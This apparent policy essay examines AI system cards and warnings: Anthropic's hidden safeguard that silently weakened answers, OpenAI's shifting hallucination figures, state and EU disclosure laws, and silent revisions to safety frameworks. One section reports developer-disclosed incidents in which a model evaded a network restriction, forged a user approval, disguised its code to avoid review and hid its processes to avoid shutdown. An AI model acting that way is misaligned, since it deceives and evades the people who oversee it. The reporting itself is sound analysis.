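Anthropic's card for Fable 5 originally contained a passage on page 13 about requests for help building frontier models, for instance with the computing systems used to train them. When Anthropic's software detected such a request, it would make the answer worse without telling the user. Willison quotes the original wording, that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". They could change the user's prompt or adjust the model itself. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

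The company's reason was that Fable 5 might speed up the work of other developers, whose models could be just as dangerous but have weaker safeguards. It admitted it was unsure how serious this risk was.

In its launch announcement, Anthropic said it would discuss "each of Fable 5's new safeguards in turn", but it left out the hidden safeguard. It described safeguards for hacking, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another. In these areas a weaker model, Opus 4.8, would answer instead, and the user would always be notified. Anthropic also said that more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. But the hidden safeguard weakened answers without switching models, so sessions it affected would have been counted among those with no switch.

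The danger was that people would rely on a bad answer. An engineer might build a quietly weakened design, whereas a visible refusal would have let them look for help elsewhere. Critics also worried that academics would not be able to measure the model's abilities properly, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. A researcher testing whether Fable 5 could help train new models might have recorded a low score without realizing that Anthropic had caused it.

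Readers of the card noticed the passage within hours. On launch day, Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quoted it alongside the announcement and argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without notice is itself misaligned. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, notes that the critics included safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. The company backed down late the next day, agreeing to send requests of this kind to Opus 4.8, with a notice.

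*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reports Anthropic's explanation for hiding a safeguard. According to the company, people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower and catches fewer innocent requests, and it let Anthropic release the model sooner. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized.

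That reasonably explains why the company hid the safeguard from users, but not why the announcement left it out. Describing the safeguard there would have revealed little, because the card was already public. Anthropic knew about the safeguard, having designed it, but wrongly told readers that the announcement covered every new one. The announcement therefore meets the test for softening, because it was less complete than the company's knowledge supported and left the information much less visible than it should have been.

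The case was fairly mild. Merck's sales card left out the VIGOR trial and gave doctors older figures that suggested the opposite, whereas Anthropic put the full facts in a public document the same day and reversed the policy within two days. Few users were affected. The omission may also have been an oversight by whoever wrote the announcement, since a warning can be softer than the evidence without anyone intending it. Only the drafts could show whether someone cut the passage.

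Anthropic replaced the original passage on June 11 and recorded the change in the card's changelog. Readers can now learn from the card that an earlier version existed, but they need a copy such as Willison's to see the original wording.

### GPT-6 Astra: a figure that changed twice

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Forlini compared archived copies of the announcement and found that several scores had changed, including the hallucination rate (how often the model makes things up).

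| Time of the copy | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| September 3, 2:23 p.m. | 4.2% | 12.2% |
| September 3, 5:20 p.m. | 2% | 9.4% |
| September 4, evening | 4.2% | 12.2% |

OpenAI had published the page shortly after 2 p.m. and then withdrawn it, so the page showed the lower rate when most people could first open it. The company told Fortune first that a software bug had caused the withdrawal, then that an internet outage had. It finally said that it could not disclose the reason, but that the reason was unrelated to the scores.

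OpenAI said that scores on most tests vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. It said it had corrected the numbers to reflect its best estimate of what users would get. Vincent Sunn Chen, who works on such tests at Snorkel AI, told Fortune that late revisions are common because the setup is often still changing in the last days before a launch.

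The explanation is plausible in general but hard to check here. A drop from 4.2% to 2% is small in percentage points, but it halves the rate, so a reader might reasonably check the model's answers less often. Chance could easily produce a difference that large between two runs of 100 questions, but rarely between two runs of 1,000. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained to Fortune that the system card doesn't give the number of questions. The rates for both models also fell and rose together, which looks more like a change of method than random variation.

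The other changes did not all favor OpenAI. A mathematics score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78%, which briefly widened Astra's lead, and then rose to 83%. But two Anthropic models gained between one and two points on a health test. OpenAI probably would not have made that change if it were just picking flattering numbers, although different teams there handle different tests and may have behaved differently.

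Judging this episode requires internal documents. If they show that someone found an error, corrected it and then discovered that the correction was wrong, OpenAI was careless at worst. If someone chose the 2% run because it looked better, this was softening through a reassuring claim, even though it lasted only about a day. A company's denial doesn't settle such a question. In 2025, Meta denied boosting its Llama 4 model's scores, but its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later admitted that the company had "fudged" them.

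OpenAI could have avoided much of the suspicion by listing the changes and the reasons for them, as Chen recommends. On June 25, two weeks after release, Anthropic changed the description of alignment risk in the Fable 5 card's summary from "low" to "very low". Without an explanation, this might have looked worse than OpenAI's changes, because it would have looked like a company weakening its own warning. But Anthropic explained in the changelog that the card's detailed section already described the risk as "very low", and readers can compare the two passages.

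### What developers volunteer

Developers also publish findings that embarrass them. In the Fable 5 card, Anthropic reports what it found when it monitored most of its internal use of Mythos 5, including tests. In one case, the model got around a network restriction after writing in its reasoning that this could count as evading security controls. In another, it made up a message from the user approving a change to an experiment, then made the change. Each kind of behavior appeared in less than 0.01% of monitored responses. Anthropic also acknowledges in the card that the model's written reasoning is harder to follow than its predecessors' and, on rare occasions, includes almost completely illegible passages.

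An outsider would have struggled to discover these cases because they came from the company's internal traffic. They help deployers who want to let the model work with little supervision. A deployer who knows about the invented message can check that an approval really came from a person.

The same card describes a case in which the model tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. In another, copies of the model that were accidentally sharing a workspace shut down one another's processes, and some disguised their own so they wouldn't be shut down. The company could easily have omitted these incidents. OpenAI has published unflattering findings too, and listed GPT-6.2's tendency to leave out known obstacles among the highlights of the model's card.

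Developers do publish some findings that make them look bad. But outsiders can't tell how many findings a company withheld, or how long it knew about a problem before publishing it.

Developers probably also find some problems easier to admit than others. Strange behavior in an experiment interests researchers and rarely leads to a lawsuit, while a plaintiff could quote a high error rate on questions about drug doses. A developer could therefore be sincerely open about strange behavior and still be cautious about disclosing such error rates.

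Developers can also reduce their voluntary disclosures without anyone's permission. Simula found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about test answers in its training data, although it still disclosed more about them than its competitors did. The outcry over Fable 5 began because Anthropic had described the hidden safeguard in its own card. If a developer had left the safeguard out, it might have avoided the criticism, at least until someone found the safeguard by testing, and other companies may have concluded as much.

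## Which AI warnings the law requires, and who wrote those laws

Since January 2026, California has required developers of the largest models to summarize their tests for catastrophic risks. Similar requirements take effect in New York and Illinois on January 1, 2027. A dozen states have passed laws on what companion chatbots must tell their users, and nine states are suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's safety and what the company told the public about it. But no American or European regulator has to approve the wording of a system card before the model's release.

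### Laws that make developers publish

The other state laws largely follow the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. It covers "frontier" models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer that releases one must publish the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers can comply by including all this in the system cards they already publish.

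The definition of catastrophic risk leaves out most of what goes wrong with chatbots. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon such as a virus, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. If a chatbot gave 10,000 people the wrong dose of a drug over a year, those errors would fall outside the definition, and the developer could leave the chatbot's error rate out of the card and still comply.

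The threshold also measures computing power rather than danger. A developer that finds a way to train an equally capable model with fewer operations than the threshold does not have to report on it. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definition.

SB 53 comes close to banning softened warnings. A frontier developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. If tests showed that a model gave novices substantial help in making a virus, and the model card called the help negligible, California's attorney general could sue. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Merck might have claimed an exemption like this for its naproxen explanation, and a court would have needed the company's internal e-mails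 to judge the claim.

An attorney general would also need internal evidence, and the developer holds most of it. SB 53 helps somewhat by protecting safety staff who report violations. It also requires developers to explain their redactions, as far as they safely can, and to keep the unredacted text for five years.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety frameworks and audits in 2028 | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
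| Scope | Models above 10^26 operations; main duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Same as California | General-purpose models, with extra duties for the most advanced |
| Who receives the main text | The public | The public | The public | Businesses that build on the model; the EU's AI Office |
| Who can reject the wording before release | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
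| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |

New York's RAISE Act has the same ban on misleading statements as California's law and nearly the same list of contents. The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services. Large developers must tell this office who owns them and whom to contact. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to it within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

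The office can also write rules that require developers to publish more. For example, it could make every developer report its results under the same headings, which would make omissions easier to spot. Such a rule would give the office control over what a card contains, but still no right to approve the card.

### The Illinois audit and the European AI Office

Illinois has gone further in checking the developer's text. Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's AI safety law on July 6, 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, which neither California nor New York requires, according to the law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

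The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The Act requires the developer to undergo this audit, whereas METR had to rely on an invitation from Anthropic.

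The auditor has to check compliance with a whole section of the law, including the ban on misleading statements, so an auditor who finds test results that contradict a card should report the contradiction. But auditors may concentrate on procedures, such as whether the right executive signed off, because these are easier to judge than whether "low" fairly describes a risk. Because the audit is annual, a misleading card could also be in use for most of a year before anyone examined it. After the audit, the developer publishes a redacted version of the auditor's report, and the state receives that version too.

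Of the four laws, only the European Union's AI Act requires developers to provide information specifically for businesses that build on their models. A company making a medical assistant, for instance, is entitled to documentation that helps it integrate the model. Developers must also give documentation to the EU's AI Office on request, and developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce serious risks.

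*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one voluntary way to meet these last duties. Developers that sign the code agree to send the AI Office a safety report before they put a model on the market, according to *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the law firm BCLP. The AI Office therefore sees the developer's reasoning at about the stage when the FDA would be negotiating a label, but the developer doesn't have to wait for the office's agreement.

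Most of the office's powers are for use afterwards. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), from the law firm Wilson Sonsini, explains that since August 2, 2026 the office has been able to demand documents, test models and require corrective measures. In serious cases it can ask a developer to restrict or recall a model. During the previous year it could only discuss compliance with developers, roughly the position Kweder described at the FDA before 2007. It still prefers to begin with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues". If these talks led a developer to change its safety report, outsiders might never learn what the office had objected to.

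The possible fines also differ greatly. A 3% fine for a developer with €10 billion in annual revenue is €300 million. In California, a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that counts as large. Drug companies face fixed fines of a similar size, but the FDA can also stop them from shipping a drug. California has no such power over a model with a misleading card.

### Messages that companion chatbots must show

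Companion chatbots are designed to act like a friend, partner or confidant over many conversations. In *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), three lawyers compare the laws on these chatbots that twelve states had passed by September 2026. Those in New York, California and Hawaii are already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Five of the laws, including Colorado's and Iowa's, cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation, with exceptions such as customer service.

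All twelve laws require chatbot providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI. New York's law requires this notice at the start of a conversation, though not more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the conversation continues. California's law requires providers to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

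An early version of California's bill would have sent the reminders to all users, according to StateScoop. Governing reports that legislators narrowed the bill considerably and that it lost some support as a result. The three-hour interval also misses a common way of using these products. A child who chats for an hour every night never gets California's first reminder, although the provider must still disclose that the chatbot is an AI.

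In these laws, the legislature decides the message and its timing, while the company mostly chooses the exact words. The disclosure "You are talking to an AI" doesn't mention any danger. California also requires a statement that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. That is closer to a warning, but a parent reading it wouldn't learn whether the problem is sexual content, emotional dependence or bad advice about self-harm.

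A more useful requirement, included in all twelve laws, is that providers detect when users express suicidal thoughts and refer them to crisis services. The referral reaches the person at risk when they need it, which a system card cannot do. Oregon also requires providers to draw on clinical best practice when deciding how the chatbot should respond if the user continues to express such thoughts.

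New York's earlier law required a notice, but a chatbot that displayed it could still tell a 13-year-old that it loved her. The state has since added stricter rules for children. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the new law on October 28 and that it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It bans a dozen kinds of "unsafe" features in companion chatbots that talk to anyone under 18. For example, a chatbot may not suggest that it has emotions or a real relationship with the child, use flattery, or encourage secrecy.

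Forbidding the behavior makes sense if a child is unlikely to act on a warning, but it is hard to define exactly what the company must stop. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told Levy that several categories are broad or undefined, and that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends". For example, praising a pupil's essay could be encouragement or flattery. A rule requiring a notice every three hours is much easier to follow, which may be one reason legislators began with notices.

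### Suing over a warning that was missing or too reassuring

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on October 14, each in its own courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win people's trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused the company of claiming that ChatGPT is safe while it does these things. Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) reports that the states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards.

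OpenAI answered that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other products lack. It pointed to parental controls, break reminders and the version for teenagers it introduced in August. It also said that no system can be perfect and that it would keep adding safeguards. That response doesn't settle whether its earlier statements were accurate, because a company can have better protections than its rivals and still have exaggerated how safe they make the product.

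The states are relying on consumer protection law, so a central issue is whether OpenAI misled people. In a failure-to-warn claim like Diana Levine's, the injured person instead usually has to show that the company knew or should have known of a danger, that it gave no adequate warning, and that a better warning would have prevented the injury.

Failure-to-warn claims traditionally concern products, and a developer can argue that a chatbot is a service or that its answers are speech. In May 2025, in Garcia v. Character Technologies, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the death of a 14-year-old boy, including a failure-to-warn claim. She declined at that early stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI, which made the chatbot, and Google settled lawsuits of this kind in January 2026, according to Axios' *Washington state considers sweeping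 new AI regulations* (2026). Juries therefore didn't decide what an adequate warning would have been.

A failure-to-warn claim fits some injuries better than others. Someone who takes a dangerous dose that a chatbot recommended could argue that a specific warning about dosing errors would have sent them to a pharmacist. The developer would reply that it had already told users to check important information, and the two sides would argue over whether that general notice was adequate. It is much less clear that any notice would have helped a suicidal teenager, and a claim that the company designed the chatbot badly is probably stronger in that case.

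Drug companies can usually meet their duty to warn by warning the doctor, who then advises the patient. AI developers lack this advantage because a person using ChatGPT at home has no one in the doctor's role. Publishing a complete system card doesn't protect a developer from these lawsuits either, since the duties in SB 53 are in addition to those under other laws.

### Who drafts the laws

Companies are helping to write the rules on what they must tell people. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026), a report for NPR, describes technology companies trying to write state safety rules that exempt some of their key products. *Six states, one playbook*, published by Transformer, examines a group of similar state bills, all but one of which exempt chatbots that are part of another service. That exemption could excuse Google and Meta, which build chatbots into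 products people already use. A teenager would then get regular reminders in a separate chatbot app but might get none from a chatbot inside a social network.

Companies also influence bills that others write. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that legislators amended the Illinois bill to address concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, an advocacy group and the state's emergency agency. The amendments clarified who could be an auditor and how to protect confidential information. Legislators also delayed the law by a year and specified that private citizens could not sue under it.

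California and New York weakened their bills before the final versions. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists the changes to SB 53, including a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and the exemption for good-faith statements. New York's RAISE Act once had penalties of $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a version that required an annual independent audit, which the final law does not require. It is unclear how many of these changes companies asked for. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul's stated reason was that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

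Advocacy groups also write bills. Three of them sponsored SB 53, and *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) offers states a model law from consumer, privacy and children's organizations. The model law would classify chatbots as products, which would remove one obstacle to failure-to-warn claims. Legislators in Arizona and Vermont have introduced versions of it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*. In Europe, the European Commission instead appointed 13 independent experts to write the code, and more than 1,000 interested parties, including developers, contributed, according to ActuIA's *AI Act*.

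The companies have a reasonable case for taking part. They know how the tests work and which details could help an attacker, and a vague rule can be impossible to follow. They also have good reason to want the same rules for everyone. California's legislature found that some developers were publishing less than others, and a developer that voluntarily publishes embarrassing results can lose customers to one that doesn't. In its reply to the eight states, OpenAI asked for policies that apply to the entire industry.

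This case is strongest for technical matters, such as how an auditor should handle secret files, and much weaker for exemptions. Google's engineers may know more than legislators about how a chatbot works, but that doesn't explain why a child should get fewer reminders when the chatbot is part of a larger service. A drug company drafts its own label, but the FDA writes the rules on what it must contain.

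### How free speech limits required warnings

The First Amendment limits which warnings American legislators can require, because it protects companies from being forced to speak as well as from being censored. The main exception comes from a 1985 Supreme Court case, Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel. Philip Zauderer, a lawyer in Ohio, advertised for clients among women injured by a contraceptive device. He promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but didn't mention that they might still have to pay court costs. The Court held that Ohio could require him to say so.

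Under the Zauderer test, a state can require sellers to give "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what they offer. The requirement must be reasonably related to a legitimate aim, such as preventing deception, and must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome. If a required message doesn't qualify for this test, the state usually needs a stronger reason for requiring it and a rule more closely fitted to that reason.

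The notice "You are talking to an AI" should pass the test easily, but a warning that a chatbot can make depression worse might not, because companies would dispute the evidence. In 2023 a federal appeals court stopped California from requiring a cancer warning for glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup, because most regulators disagreed that it causes cancer. The test therefore pushes legislators toward messages that are true of every chatbot, which reveal little about the dangers of a particular one.

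A court can block even a factual notice if it is too burdensome. Apparently no appeals court has ruled yet on the companion chatbot notices, and the nearest case concerns AI-generated election videos. California required parodies to carry a label in letters as large as any others on the screen. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked that requirement, partly because the label could fill the whole screen and obscure the parody. A short line every three hours interferes far less with a conversation, so the decision probably doesn't threaten the chatbot notices.

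Laws that require developers to describe their own tests raise a different problem. In X Corp. v. Bonta, also in 2024, an appeals court blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech and extremism. The court thought this forced them to express opinions on controversial subjects. A developer might make the same objection to describing what it counts as a catastrophic risk. California could answer that a test result is a fact about a product, and that SB 53 lets the developer choose its own thresholds and words. That freedom makes a system card hard to check, but it may also make the law easier to defend in court.

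## Changing a warning after release

Most legal duties on system cards arise when a developer releases a model. Some dangers become apparent only later, so a card that was accurate at release can soon be incomplete. Drug labels also become incomplete after release, and researchers have measured how often.

### How often drug labels turn out to be incomplete

Most of the main trials behind a drug's approval enroll fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist, so they tend to miss harms that are rare or slow to develop.

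In *Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications*, Lasser, Allen and colleagues (2002) studied the 548 new drugs that the FDA approved from 1975 to 1999. They searched 26 annual volumes of a standard compendium of drug labels for boxed warnings added after each drug first appeared. They also counted the drugs that companies or the FDA withdrew for safety reasons. Forty-five drugs gained a boxed warning and 16 left the market. Five did both, so 56 drugs (10.2%) had one or both outcomes.

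That figure is too low as a forecast because drugs approved in 1998 had been on sale for less than two years when the study ended. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated that a new drug had a 20% chance of gaining a boxed warning or being withdrawn within 25 years. Half of the changes came within seven years of approval, and half of the withdrawals within two. The FDA replied that the analysis overstated the problem, according to *Safety of drugs not known for years, study says* (2002). But the researchers were cautious in one respect, because they did not count new risks that companies added elsewhere in the label.

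In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. They found a later safety problem with 32% of them, typically about four years after approval. They also counted safety announcements by the FDA, which Lasser and colleagues did not, so this doesn't show that drugs became more dangerous.

Drugs that the FDA approved close to its review deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later problems. That fits the complaint that deadlines leave too little time to settle the label. However, difficult applications probably also take longer to review, and drugs approved in under 200 days had less than half the usual rate of later problems.

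A label can also stay incomplete after the danger is known. Lasser and colleagues noticed that in 1983 the heart drug timolol gained a boxed warning about stopping treatment suddenly. Two similar drugs, metoprolol and atenolol, got the same warning in 1985 and 1987, and three others still had none.

### What changes once an AI model is in use

An AI model can change after release while keeping its name, whereas a drug's active ingredient stays the same after approval and people mostly just learn more about it. Lovely (2025), in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, describes an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model affirm almost anything users told it. OpenAI rolled the update back. A card describing the model's earlier behavior would have been wrong while the update was in use, even if every test behind it had been sound.

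The European code of practice by Samwald and colleagues lists events that should make a developer revisit its safety report, such as further training and access to new tools. A chatbot that can only talk can't forward anyone's private files, but it might once it can read web pages and send e-mail. New uses matter too, as when a hospital adopts a model that its developer tested mainly on programming.

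The code also covers serious incidents and near misses, including those involving a similar model from another company. That could prevent delays like the one with the three heart drugs. If one company's chatbot encourages a user's delusions, other developers have a reason to check theirs before they have a case of their own. Better tests can also require an update, since they may show that earlier results were too favorable.

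### Silent changes to safety frameworks

The best evidence on how developers revise their published texts is about safety frameworks, the standing documents that list the dangers they test for and how they will respond. A framework isn't a warning to users, but it affects later warnings. If a developer drops a test from its framework, it may never get a result that should have appeared in a system card.

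In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks, except for three versions that could not be retrieved. Seven developers had published more than one version. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions to find material changes. A change was material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who was responsible, how binding it was, what the developer would disclose or what would follow from a result, but not if it only improved the phrasing.

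Zhu then compared each change with the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post. Zhu classed a change as "announced" if someone who read only that account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction, "partially announced" if the account mentioned the subject without the substance or direction of the change, and "silent" if the account didn't identify the change at all.

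Microsoft's February 2026 revision of its framework contains an example of a partial announcement. The company had promised to discuss improvements to the framework every six months and changed this to every twelve. In the changelog, it described the change as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", without saying that reviews would be half as frequent.

Zhu calculated the rate of silent changes for the eight of twelve pairs that came with an account of the revisions. Those pairs contained 392 material changes, of which 64% were silent if partially announced changes count as silent (the strict rate) and 30% if they don't (the lenient rate). The other four pairs have no rate because they were all from xAI, which published no account of its revisions.

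### One revision worked through

Anthropic's move from version 2.2 to version 3.0 of its framework, in February 2026, involved 86 material changes.

| How Anthropic's account treated the change | Changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Announced it | 28 | Loosening a promise to pause training if security measures were not ready |
| Partially announced it | 31 | Dropping the rule that a large enough increase in computing power triggers a full assessment |
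| Did not identify it | 27 | Dropping a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards |

The strict rate is 27 plus 31, divided by 86, or 67%. The lenient rate is 27 divided by 86, or 31%.

Anthropic was open about the main point of the revision, and its account of more than 14,000 words explained why it was giving up some promises to act alone. A reader who finished it would have understood the company's reasoning but still not known about the list. Across the eight pairs, longer accounts were only slightly less likely to omit changes. Accounts with more separate items did better, although eight pairs are too few to be sure.

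### Which way the changes went

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments in all twelve pairs, 75% weakened or removed the commitment, or moved it to another document. This figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If all of those counted as strengthening, the share of weakening changes would be 48%. That is probably too generous to the developers, since a new commitment can be trivial, but the 75% figure alone may overstate the frameworks' overall decline. Zhu also counted changes that both strengthened and weakened a commitment as weakening. Excluding them lowers the 75% to 70%.

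Developers were silent about weakened commitments more often than strengthened ones, at 70% against 52% on the strict measure. On the lenient measure the rates were 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So developers were about as likely to omit any mention of a strengthening as of a weakening, but they were vaguer about weakenings. Google DeepMind, for instance, had given a doubling of the pace of AI progress as an example of when one of its thresholds would apply. It deleted the number and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

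Vague wording does not prove an intent to mislead. Zhu points out that the people who write changelogs may simply be enthusiastic about the new parts.

### How far to trust the figures

Language models did most of the coding. Anthropic's Claude made the first pass, and only Zhu, who had written the rules, checked the results by hand. When two other Claude models coded a sample, they agreed well with Zhu on which changes were material. They agreed much less on which ones the developer had announced, falling below a common minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were about whether an account was specific enough to count as a full announcement.

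After Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. It seems safe to say that developers' accounts leave out or blur a large part of what changes, but it is less clear how much they leave out altogether.

The strict rate also depends on the unit of counting, and is 49% if one announced change is enough for a whole section to count as announced. The main rates also exclude Anthropic's most open revisions, the five out of seven for which it published a redline. A redline shows every edit, so none of those changes are silent by Zhu's definition.

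The study leaves out system cards and usage policies, and apparently nobody has measured unannounced changes to them. A system card mostly reports test results for one model, so developers may revise it less often, or for different reasons, than they revise a framework.

### Edits under an unchanged version number

Developers sometimes replace a file without giving it a new version number. Zhu found nine such replacements, most of them for trivial reasons such as a misspelled name. But Meta changed the scope of its framework this way in early 2025. The original covered models that would match or exceed the most advanced ones, and the replacement left out the words "match or". The replacement would therefore not have covered a new Meta model that only matched the best existing ones. Both files were labeled version 1.1, so readers could not tell from the version number which text a citation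 referred to.

Most known edits to system cards, such as Anthropic's corrections to the Fable 5 card, are smaller. ConductAtlas is a service that saves and compares copies of companies' policies. Its record *OpenAI GPT-5 System Card* (2026) describes an edit that September, in which OpenAI removed a link to an article about a security incident and added three other links. The text on biological risk stayed the same.

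Readers may miss a change even when there is a redline. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level, ASL-4, by the time it had a model at the third. When it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections in May 2025, Lovely argued that it had quietly dropped the promise. Anthropic answered that the 2023 policy was outdated, and later that its current policy did define the capabilities that would require the fourth level. Lovely replied that the promised tests for early signs of those capabilities were still missing.

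Anthropic's main version history didn't mention that the company had removed the promise, but a redline linked from the same page discussed the removal, as Lovely noted in a correction. So Anthropic had disclosed the change, but in a place where even a journalist writing about it could miss it.

### What the law requires when a text changes

California's SB 53 and the European code both contain duties on revising frameworks. Zhu proposes a stricter one.

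| | California | European code | Zhu's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer writes | A justification for a material change | A changelog of how and why the text changed | A list of every material change and its direction |
| Who receives it | The public | The EU's AI Office; the public gets a summary only where needed to assess or reduce serious risks | Anyone who reads the framework |
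| Deadline | 30 days | Five business days after the company confirms the update | That of the law it is added to |

In Microsoft's changelog entry, "To align with regulatory obligations" is a reason, so it might satisfy California's requirement. "Adjusting the update cadence" arguably describes how the text changed, which the European code calls for. Under Zhu's proposal, the entry would have to read something like "Reviews every twelve months instead of every six: weaker", which is shorter than many justifications and much harder to misread.

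Under the proposal, developers would have to decide which changes are material, and they could leave out awkward ones by calling them editorial. Zhu suggests that a redline would satisfy the duty automatically, but a redline doesn't label the direction of a change. In the one redlined revision that Zhu traced, two of the five material changes had no stated direction anywhere. The best version would probably combine a redline for completeness with a short list for readers.

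The duties on system cards leave a larger gap. In California, a developer must publish a new report when it releases a new or "substantially modified" model, and its own framework describes how it decides which modifications are substantial. If the developer discovers a serious danger in an unchanged model six months after release, this rule doesn't require it to update the report. Its incident reports to the state are exempt from public records requests, and the public will get only anonymized annual totals.

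A developer that signs the European code must update a model's safety report when new evidence undermines it. If the developer's own change to the model undermines the report, as adding a tool might, the developer must finish the update before offering the changed model. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions. These rules help keep the report current, but a business that uses the model may see only a summary of it, or nothing.

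### An unequal rule for AI warnings

A drug company can strengthen a warning at once but needs the FDA's approval to weaken one. AI developers could follow a similar rule. They could strengthen a warning at any time, but to weaken one they would have to publish the old text, the new text and their reasons, then wait a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, before making the change. For a few very serious dangers, they would also need approval from someone outside the company.

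The main reason to treat weakening a warning differently from strengthening it is the developer's incentives. A developer that weakens a warning may gain customers, while the users who rely on it have no part in the decision. Requiring the developer to give reasons also creates a record from the time, which was so valuable in the Vioxx case. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to explain why it halved Astra's published hallucination rate, but could have restored the higher figure immediately.

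The rule would have to cover deleted sentences and the other forms of softening seen in drug labels, such as less prominent placement and added reassurance. If an edit strengthens one part of a warning and weakens another, the developer should have to give notice of the weakened part. Corrected typos and links should be exempt, or the important notices would get lost among dozens of trivial ones.

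AI developers could also get around the rule by leaving an unwelcome warning out of the next model's card while keeping the old card unchanged, an option drug companies mostly lack. A new card can follow within months, as when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 about eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra. To prevent such omissions, the rule should treat the previous model's warnings as the starting point for the new card. If the new model no longer has the problem, the developer can say so and cite the test.

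A more serious objection is that the rule could discourage warnings. A developer that can add a warning in an hour but can't easily remove it may wait until it is certain the warning is needed. The drug system counters this by requiring manufacturers to revise the label once there is reasonable evidence of a hazard, and through the threat of lawsuits. An AI rule that makes warnings easier to add than to remove would need a similar duty, because a developer that is only permitted to strengthen a warning may choose not to.

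### When the warning was wrong

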